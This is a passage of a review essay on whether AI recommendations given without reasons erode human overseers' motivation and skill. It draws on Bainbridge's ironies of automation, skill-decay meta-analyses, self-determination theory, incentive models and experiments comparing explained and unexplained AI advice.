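# Whether opaque AI advice erodes the motivation and skill of human overseers

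## What the claim says and what would test it

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an automated system and can step in when it goes wrong. For example, a doctor oversees AI when performing a colonoscopy with computer-aided detection (CADe). The doctor steers a camera through the patient's bowel, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles an adenoma, but doesn't explain why. The doctor then looks at the spot and decides whether the software is right.

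The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, on the expectation that people will catch the systems' mistakes. A common worry is that overseers who receive recommendations day after day, without being able to follow the reasons for them, may stop trying, stop checking and eventually lose the skill they need to judge the recommendations.

### Opaque advice

Opaque advice is a recommendation whose reasons the recipient cannot see or follow. The same system can therefore be clear to one person and opaque to another, a point that Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take from Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on opacity. They call a system opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, including its developers, for instance because its internal layers have no meaning that a person can identify.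 A system is opaque in practice when a particular user cannot understand it, though somebody else might. The user may lack technical training, or may have the training but face too many connections to trace. A doctor with a patient on the table doesn't have the time. Some developers also retrain their systems every few weeks, so a version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it.

Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all machine-learning systems with large training sets are opaque in both ways. If they are right, researchers cannot compare such a system with a transparent version of it. They can only vary whether the user receives the advice alone, with a confidence figure, or with a written reason. Even a written reason may leave the advice as opaque as before. Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that a generated explanation may not match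 the computation behind the recommendation, so the clinician has to check the explanation too.

Whether a process is opaque is also a separate question from whether its output is hard to check. Software might solve a sudoku by an inscrutable method, and anyone could still verify the finished grid in a minute. A clinical risk score may use simple arithmetic, yet no one can check the 12% risk it gives against the individual patient. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Medicine has both kinds of task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) observes that a doctor can easily check a flagged region by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez thinks this could explain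 why AI help raised detection rates in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but did not improve physicians' scores in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review found, but acknowledges that no one has tested this explanation.

On this account the colonoscopy box is opaque but easy to check. However, the doctor can check only the boxes that appear. When the software misses an adenoma, there is no box, and the doctor can discover the miss only by searching the whole bowel wall as carefully as if the software were off. So even when an aid's outputs are easy to check, part of the job depends entirely on the doctor's own skill and attention.

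### Lost skill, slack checking and withdrawal

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. For example, a radiologist who could once find faint tumours alone may no longer be able to after years of seeing the software's reading first. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work from the start, as might happen to a trainee who has never read a scan without the software. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) adds mis-skilling, in which clinicians adopt the AI's errors or biases. A study that measures people before and after they get an AI system can detect deskilling but will miss never-skilling, because trainees who have always used the system have no earlier performance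 to compare.

Complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. An insurance clerk who samples one decision in a hundred is complacent if the system gets one in ten wrong, but may be allocating time sensibly if it almost never errs. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. For example, a judge may follow a wrong reoffending score because, after seeing that it is high, she notices mainly the facts that fit it. A doctor may miss an adenoma because the software drew no box around it. Overreliance is a narrower term that means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

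Disengagement means putting less effort, attention or interest into a task, whatever one's ability. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw something close to the beginnings of this in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes, two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution and the points the AI had awarded. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants asked for more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, among other things. The workshops had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the frustration came from the lack of reasons for the AI's grades and how much from the number of tests and the short deadline.

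### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, give the fullest account of what makes oversight work in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The table lists the conditions and marks where they think the overseer's expertise, the overseer's motivation or a system that people can understand contributes.

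| Condition | What the overseer must have | Expertise | Motivation | Understandable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | Yes | No | No |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and its remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-control | The ability to settle on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | No | Yes | No |
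| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | No | Yes | No |

An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks causal power. Someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles may have a working button and good intentions but still lack self-control, if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An overseer who is unwilling to make the effort lacks fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

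Sterz and colleagues do not treat competence as a fifth condition because, they reason, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. Skill therefore matters mainly for epistemic access. An experienced physician, for example, is more likely to notice that a diagnosis is wrong. Motivation affects the conditions in three ways, by sustaining the intention to reduce risk, the attention this takes and the effort to stay informed.

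Opacity, by contrast, appears in only one row. In this scheme, failing to understand the system directly reduces only an overseer's epistemic access. The claim that opacity erodes motivation and skill is considerably stronger. It implies that advice without reasons also damages overseers' attention and intentions, and then reduces their epistemic access a second time by eroding the expertise it depends on. The analysis by Sterz and colleagues is conceptual and does not establish any of these further effects.

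### The links in the claim

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four causal statements:

1. Opacity lowers effort.
2. Less effort means less practice.
3. Less practice lowers skill.
4. Lower skill means missed errors.

Opacity could lower overseers' effort or raise it, and only experiments can establish which effect is stronger. When the reasons are hidden, the only way to check a recommendation may be to redo the whole task, and people will be tempted not to. But Wood and Rebera list lower trust among the consequences of opacity, and a distrustful overseer may well check more. Showing the reasons does not guarantee effort either, because a persuasive explanation can, as Sánchez warns, raise clinicians' trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

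Effort and practice can also vary independently. A doctor who concentrates hard on approving recommendations all day gets practice at approving, not at diagnosing. Natali and colleagues describe this shift from diagnosing to validating in clinical work. A doctor who makes little effort when the software is on may still keep in practice by working without it on other days. The least controversial step is that skills fade without practice, although the rate must differ from one skill to another, and Natali and colleagues note that the decline is often too gradual to notice. Whether lower skill then leads to missed errors depends on how hard the output is to check. Almost any endoscopist can dismiss a box drawn around a bubble, but spotting a wrong diagnosis takes nearly as much skill as making the right one.

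Overseers who have lost no skill will still miss errors if they don't look for them. The distinction matters in practice because a change of incentives or a better-designed job could restore attention fairly quickly, whereas lost skill needs retraining. Telling the two apart requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the system. An inattentive expert should do about as well as ever, while one who has lost skill will do worse. Unaided performance is therefore the deciding test of the skill half of the claim.

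Some of the papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat overreliance as the cause of deskilling, and others treat it as the result. Both could be true, since a person who can no longer do the task has little choice but to accept what the system recommends.

### Other causes of the same decline

Even if overseers of an opaque system do become careless and rusty, opacity may not be the cause. The most obvious alternative explanation is disuse. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice its supervisors depend on, and a system with perfectly legible reasons would take it away too. Another possible cause is high reliability. Sterz and colleagues accept that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system nearly always works, and that a long run without mishap can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

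A heavy workload can have the same effect. An overseer with a few seconds per alert cannot check properly, however clear the reasons, and an exhausted one may not try. Lack of authority is a less obvious cause. If an organisation ignores its overseers' objections, they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, and they would probably lose the motivation to object. Even a small burden can discourage overseers, so someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful recommendation stand. In real workplaces these causes tend to accompany opacity, because an organisation that installs a complex and accurate system often raises the caseload and changes people's duties at the same time. Observation alone will therefore rarely isolate the effect of opacity.

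### A test that would settle it

An experiment could isolate the effect of opacity by varying opacity and length of exposure separately. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to receive either bare recommendations or recommendations with reasons that similar clinicians could follow in an earlier check. Both groups would get the same recommendations on the same cases, with the same mistakes, to hold accuracy constant. They would also have the same caseload and the same power to overrule the AI. Within each group, some would use the system for a week and others for many months. A further group would work without AI throughout. At the end, everyone would do the task unaided.

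A little algebra shows why both factors have to vary. Let *S* be unaided performance at the end, *E* the length of exposure to AI advice, and *O* a marker that equals 1 when the advice is opaque and 0 when its reasons are clear. If losses build up steadily, which is a simplification, then

*S* = *S*₀ − *bE* − *dOE*

where *S*₀ is the performance of people who never had the AI. The term *b* is the loss per unit of time from having any such aid at all, disuse included, and *d* is the extra loss that opacity causes. The skill half of the claim amounts to saying that *d* is greater than zero. A study that compares users of one opaque system with non-users measures *b* + *d*, and no increase in sample size will split the sum.

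Reading reasons takes time and may teach people something, so another group should receive text of the same length that contains no reasons. Researchers should record the time spent on each case to test whether opacity lowers effort. In the unaided test, they should count skipped problems separately from wrong answers, since giving up may reflect motivation more than ability. A last round, with the AI back on and errors planted in its advice, would test whether any lost skill leads to missed errors. Trainees and experts would need separate samples. Greengrass has proposed part of this design for medicine. The proposal would record how much of the reasoning clinicians still do during AI-supported cases and compare this with the same clinicians' later performance without the AI. That would provide evidence about practice and skill, but the proposal does not vary opacity independently.

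Most existing studies vary people's exposure to AI help but not how clear that help is. In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 308 people had AI help during a learning phase and 277 did not, after which both groups worked alone. This design can show how access to help affects later performance, but not whether clearer or more obscure help would have had the same effect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, varied how much a request for AI help cost. Participants used help more when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone, though they may have differed from those who did not ask. The paper leaves variation in AI accuracy and explanation quality to future work.

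The medical literature offers even less evidence. The systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues covers 22 papers, of which six report interviews and 16 are reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence on doctors' unaided skill after exposure to AI. In that study, a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, Polish endoscopists working unaided found fewer adenomas after their clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CADe).

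## Theories of why opaque advice might weaken overseers

Most of the case against opaque advice rests on theory, because there is so little direct evidence. The theories come from engineering psychology, memory research, economics and the study of motivation. Most of them would apply to any automated system, even one that explained its reasons clearly, so the question for each is where opacity makes a difference.

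### Automation removes the practice that a takeover needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge argued that taking over requires practised skill, a working knowledge of the plant and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing, and that automation undermines all three.

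An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and in a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a novice. The operator will also find it hard to tell whether a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction caused a swing in the output.

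Knowledge also fades, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge added that people develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens. Some people in the industry gave an early description of never-skilling when they worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. In manual plants, they would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has not been following the process and must act on very little information. Alarms also tend to go off when the plant is behaving unusually, which calls for more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely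 need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

None of this depends on opacity, which Bainbridge raises only when discussing monitoring. A plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if the computer was installed to make up for inadequate human judgement, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. The alternative is to have the computer use methods and speeds that a person can follow, even if they are less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement.

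In this account, opacity makes errors harder to catch but does not by itself reduce the operator's skill over time. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, but this also applies to advice that comes with reasons. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

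### Which skills fade fastest

How much this matters depends on how quickly skills fade. Psychologists measure the decline by training people on a task and retesting them after a period without practice. The standard summary is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports its finding that people lost almost nothing within a day of training, but more than one standard deviation after a year or more without practice. A loss of one standard deviation would take an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores.

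Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by 0.33. An overseer's work is mostly cognitive, and accuracy matters most, so these figures suggest that oversight skills are among the fastest to decline. In colonoscopy, for example, the doctor still steers the camera on every procedure and should keep that skill, but may get worse at recognising adenomas because the software now does this first.

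But these figures are a weak basis for predicting what happens to professionals. About half the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. Arthur et al. (2025) point out that research on skill decay relies mainly on simple tasks such as memorising word lists. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only skills that involve movement, the loss of accuracy within the first week was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 in the original.

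Tatel then added newer studies with longer gaps and found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. In the journal version of this analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Those rates apply only to skills with a motor component, and much of an AI overseer's work has none. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of work-related training, covers more kinds of task. It found a smaller overall loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear straight-line relationship with time, but it also found the greatest losses on tasks that were cognitively demanding and needed little physical effort.

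The order in which skills fade is therefore better established than the speed. Most of these studies test people who have stopped doing a task, but an overseer still sees cases every day and may sometimes work without the system. Tatel found signs that even occasional chances to perform a skill affect how fast it declines, so the rates for complete disuse probably overstate how much skill a working overseer would lose.

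### Competence, autonomy and the will to check

An overseer may also stop trying while still able to do the job. The usual explanation comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that people have innate psychological needs for competence (feeling effective at what one does), autonomy (acting on one's own values and interests) and relatedness (connection to other people). They give the example of a man who loses himself in playing the keyboard in the evening, but who would not enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he felt unable to master the piece.

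Deci and Ryan argue that people whose psychological needs go unmet often adapt by making fewer direct attempts to satisfy them, unlike hungry people, who look harder for food. They may comply, defy or become helpless, and these reactions can perpetuate themselves. Checking a difficult recommendation is a complex task that involves deep processing of information. In a later article, Deci and Ryan (2008) report that autonomous motivation predicts persistence and helps performance most on such tasks.

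Opaque advice could frustrate both competence and autonomy. A doctor who disagrees with an unexplained diagnosis, and never learns who was right, gets no sense of mastering the job. If she must also sign off on decisions she cannot question, they will hardly feel like her own. The theory then predicts that she may approve whatever the system recommends, give up caring, or override the system out of resentment, which is the opposite of overreliance. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

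*Self++* (2026), a proposal for designing AI assistance in extended reality, warns explicitly that opaque recommendation logic, along with designs that maximise engagement or manipulate users, steers people's behaviour and erodes their sense of authorship. However, the research it cites concerns manipulative design. A diagnostic aid that gives no reasons isn't designed to maximise the doctor's engagement, so it may not have the same effect.

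A bigger difficulty is that many things besides opacity can frustrate these needs. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 senior software engineering students who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some students relied on the AI more and more until they were stuck with code they had created but could not understand, which made them rely on the AI even more. They described shame, frustration and emotional distance from their work. Drawing on self-determination theory, Cassee and colleagues suggest that deadlines outside the students' control undermined autonomy, and that working beside an AI that seemed more knowledgeable than they were undermined competence. Neither cause is opacity, and a system that gave clear explanations and was nearly always right might weaken a person's sense of competence just as much.

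Opacity did help keep these students stuck, but one team got unstuck by learning more about the programming framework it was using. Its members watched tutorials for three hours and concluded that the AI could not handle the framework properly. The AI was no more transparent than before, but the team now knew enough to judge its output. The study relied on surveys and focus groups without a comparison group, so the explanation for the students' loss of motivation remains an interpretation. It would also be hard to tell from surveys of overseers which need had suffered. *Who is serving whom?*, which examines technology dependence and engagement at work, notes that satisfaction of the three needs is usually strongly correlated.

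### When checking stops paying

People may also stop checking advice because it isn't worth the effort. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes people as weighing effort against benefit when they hand mental work to a machine, though they rarely do so deliberately. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how opacity could lead them to stop checking.

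Suppose that an AI system makes an error in 2% of cases. Each missed error costs 100, and checking a case costs 1, in whatever units the reviewer cares about. The value of a check is then

value = error rate × share of errors that a check catches × cost of a missed error

If the system gives clear reasons and a check catches 80% of errors, the value of a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6. This exceeds the cost of 1, so checking is worthwhile. If the reasons are hidden and a check catches only 30% of errors, the value falls to 0.6, and a rational reviewer stops checking even without any loss of skill or motivation. With these numbers, checking breaks even when it catches half of all errors.

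Suppose instead that the system is fully transparent and its error rate falls to 0.5%. A check that catches 80% of errors is now worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.4, so the reviewer again stops checking. High reliability alone has the same effect on checking as opacity. Better explanations could not get the reviewer to resume checking, because even a check that caught every error would be worth only 0.5.

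The harm differs between the two situations, though an employer who looked only at how often reviewers check would see no difference. Without checks, the opaque system causes an average loss of 2 per case and the reliable one 0.5. Neither reviewer is complacent in the strict sense, since neither would gain by checking more.

The result also depends on how much of the loss from a missed error falls on the reviewer. If she bears only half of it, a check that catches 80% of errors at the 2% error rate is worth 0.8 to her, and she stops checking even though the advice is perfectly clear. An employer could pay her to stay vigilant, but *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Bastani and Cachon in which this becomes so expensive as the AI grows more reliable that a firm may prefer a less reliable one.

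### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The calculation above treats each case separately, so skipping a check has no effect on later cases. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model how reviewers' skill changes over time. In their model, an organisation uses an automated checker and skilled staff to look for errors. The checker sometimes fails, and the staff must then find errors without it. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation decides how much to pay for so as to minimise the total cost of upkeep and missed errors.

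Evidence from people and from the checker adds up. In the numerical example, the share of errors that the organisation detects is

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Here *K* is the staff's trained skill, *G* is the information from the checker, which drops to zero when the checker fails, and 0.25 is what people without specific training could notice. The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

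Gan and Gan compare organisations that are identical except for the quality of their checkers. Each has just been through a long period in which its checker worked.

| Checker | *G* | Skill kept (*K*) | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
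| More informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But the organisation using it does no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. People without task-specific training would detect about 13%.

Overseer skill has diminishing returns when a checker already finds nearly everything. In this example, one more unit of skill would raise detection by only about 0.2 percentage points with the best checker running, but by about 16 points with it down. Since the checker works 80% of the time, the organisation does not find the extra skill worth paying for.

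No one in the model is careless, and the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Its choice works out well on average. Over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%.

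Retraining after a failure only partly solves the problem, because training takes time. Gan and Gan give a separate example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above a required skill level throughout an interruption, the organisation must start with 1.37 times that level. This gives some support to rules requiring regular practice, which airline and nuclear regulators already impose. The organisation can also accept more false alarms while the checker is down. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would lift the lowest detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

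The percentages in the example come from chosen parameters, such as a 15% loss of staff skill each period, not from data. The model's more basic assumptions are that people can contribute evidence of their own, that the organisation notices when the checker fails and that errors are no more common during a failure. The model also requires skill to become less useful as the checker improves. Gan and Gan show that this holds under fairly broad conditions, but note that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, in which case a better checker need not erode skill.

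The model is about disuse and does not represent opacity. A checker that explained every verdict would lead to the same loss of skill as an equally informative one that explained nothing. If anything, extending the model to opacity suggests the opposite of the usual worry. If staff cannot make full use of an opaque checker's output, the checker is less informative in practice, and the organisation has more reason to keep its staff skilled.

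### Doubt may sharpen attention, and explanations may dull it

The reviewer in the earlier example knew the system's error rate, but real reviewers have to guess it, and opacity may affect the guess. Suppose a reviewer distrusts an unexplained recommendation and believes the error rate is 4% when it is really 2%. Even if her checks catch only 30% of errors, each check seems worth 0.04 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.2, so she keeps checking. A fluent explanation could instead convince her that the error rate is only 0.5%. She would then value a check at 0.4 and stop, although checking the explained advice is really worth 1.6.

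Doubt could also protect skill, since a person who doesn't believe the system may redo the work from scratch. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators made the decisions themselves despite having a computer aid. Overall performance was worse because checking the computer added to their workload, but the operators presumably stayed in practice. This kind of distrust may be hard to sustain in a busy clinic.

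Clear information may even hinder learning. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display they could take in without thinking. The same might apply to a well-written explanation of a diagnosis. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) raises almost the opposite concern, that explanations can overload working memory, which worsens decisions and erodes people's autonomy. Both concerns could be justified, depending on how long and difficult the explanation is.

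Economic theory also offers some support for withholding information. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Lu and Tomlin in which a manager who is given the full AI demand forecast can reduce their effort so much that the AI loses value to the firm. Partial disclosure works better in that model. However, the model covers disclosure of the forecast, not the reasons for it, so the result applies to explanations only by analogy.

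### What data could contradict

Each of these theories predicts something that could turn out to be false.

| Theory | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice (Bainbridge) | Unaided performance falls as hands-on work falls, even if the system gives clear reasons | People who only monitor for many months do as well unaided as those who kept working by hand |
| Skill retention | Judgement and diagnosis fade sooner than physical skills | Physical skills fade first in the same people |
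| Self-determination | Advice that people cannot question makes them feel less competent and autonomous, and their effort then drops | Those feelings decline and effort holds up, or effort drops without any change in them |
| Incentive to check | Checking depends on the error rate, the stakes and the share of errors that a check catches | People check a system with few errors as much as one with many, at the same stakes |
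| Skill as a reserve (Gan and Gan) | Where a better checker leads to less practice, unaided detection falls | Unaided detection stays the same despite much less practice |
| Doubt | People check unexplained advice more closely than explained advice | They check it less closely, or equally |
| Lulling explanations | People accept wrong advice more often when it comes with reasons | Reasons make them accept it less often |

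Self-determination theory and the incentive calculation both allow for people to stop checking opaque advice, so a drop in checking would not show which is right, but offering a bonus for every error caught might. In the earlier example, a bonus that doubled the stakes would raise the value of checking opaque advice from 0.6 to 1.2, and a reviewer who had stopped for lack of incentive should start again at once. Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomous motivation from controlled motivation, which a bonus would tend to produce. If they are right, the reviewer might open more cases but still not think hard about them, and would continue to miss the errors that take thought to find.

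## Experiments that vary how much reasoning the AI shows

In theory, seeing an AI's reasons could make overseers either more alert or more complacent. Researchers can test this by giving some people only the AI's answer and others the same answer with an explanation. Most such experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice. A few also test people afterwards without the AI, which comes closest to measuring skill.

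### Learning from an answer and learning from a reason

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, in random order. The first question on a fact measured what they already knew. The second came with some kind of help, and the third, without help, measured what they had learned.

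The measure was the share of the possible improvement that people actually made:

*c* = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% right to 75% right has made half of the possible gain and scores 0.5. If accuracy falls, the formula divides the drop by the starting accuracy instead.

The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Participants read that it was right most of the time, though it was always right. In the first experiment (251 people), it recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact as its reason. In the second (268 people), participants saw the recommendation and the reason only after choosing a meal themselves, and could then change their choice. In the third (221 people), the assistant gave the reason but no recommendation. For example, participants might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrate, and had to work out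 which meal this favoured. The idea of leaving out the recommendation came partly from an experiment on navigation displays, in which people learned more from a map without turn arrows.

Every participant also answered questions about some facts without the AI. For some of these facts, the website showed only whether the answer was correct, and for others it also showed an explanation.

| Help from the AI | Improvement while the AI helped | Learning after the AI's help | Learning after hearing only "right" or "wrong" | Learning after feedback with an explanation |
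|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and reason | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Reason only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help led to better choices at the time than hearing only "right" or "wrong", with effect sizes (*r*) of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31 (0.1 is considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). But when the AI recommended a meal, people learned no more than they did from this minimal feedback. They learned significantly more only when the AI gave a reason and left the choice to them (*r* = 0.23). A replication with 300 people (270 by another count in the paper) gave similar results.

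Opacity is an unlikely cause of the lack of learning. The AI's reason was a short, true sentence that almost anyone could follow, and people learned a good deal from the same kind of sentence when they read it after answering. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who already had an answer did not need to work through the reason. They inferred this from how much people learned and did not measure engagement directly.

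The most important comparison, between a reason with a recommendation and a reason without one, is between participants in separate experiments. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid crowdworkers. The replication used only volunteers and had the same result, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference. The display might explain part of it, because green arrows pointed to the reason in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from reasons alone (0.388) than those who enjoy it less (0.255).

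No group received a recommendation without a reason. Such a group might have learned less, but there was little room for a drop, because explained recommendations taught people no more than the word "correct" did.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation, though. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) suspected that explanations usually teach little because they justify the AI's choice without addressing what the reader had in mind.

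The researchers asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and that Natalie could do it indoors in a group, as she likes to. A contrastive explanation mentions that many people would choose resistance training, then covers only the difference between the two, which is that pilates does more for flexibility. To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the answers of crowdworkers who had worked alone.

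Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14, while people working alone picked the best exercise about 30% of the time. The test scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct in the final unaided test | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
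| None | 32% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion with a one-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the participant's own earlier answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice did 0.35 standard deviations better in the unaided test than those who saw one-sided explanations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). While the AI was helping, they were almost as accurate, with 56% correct compared with 58% for one-sided explanations and 57% for people who answered first. One-sided explanations brought no statistically clear gain in skill over having no AI. It is less certain that the prediction itself mattered, because its advantage over a random alternative was only marginal (*p* = 0.09).

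The researchers dropped people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it, which may make the groups with AI help look better than they were. This would not affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

A contrastive explanation covers fewer points than a one-sided one because it leaves out everything the two options have in common. People therefore learned more when shown less reasoning, as long as it dealt with a mistake they might well have made. This counts against the simple view that people keep up their skills better when an AI reveals more of its reasoning.

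The extra learning did not protect people from bad advice either. They followed more than half of the AI's wrong suggestions, regardless of which explanation they saw. When the AI was wrong, they chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. The experiment's design made these errors hard to catch, because the AI's wrong suggestion was always the most tempting wrong answer and the predicted contrast offered a worse one.

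### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Other experiments test whether explanations help people catch errors, and an influential early one had discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had more than 1,500 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

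On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Overall, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, so they learned to rely on the AI less.

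In that experiment, even the people without explanations saw a confidence score, which is a clue about when to be careful. Several later experiments include people who get an answer without reasons. The closest to professional oversight is *AI Transparency Paradox*, for which Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years. For each of 15 cases, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw the AI's advice and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Half of the conditions gave only the advice, as a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, and the others added clinical reasons such as the patient's symptoms and test results.

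When the AI was right, students put an average of 87.4% on the correct diagnosis after advice without an explanation and 93.7% after advice with one. When it was wrong, they put an average of 14.3% on the correct diagnosis without an explanation and 9.4% with one. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different effects, a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. In both sets of figures, explanations helped on average only because the AI was usually right.

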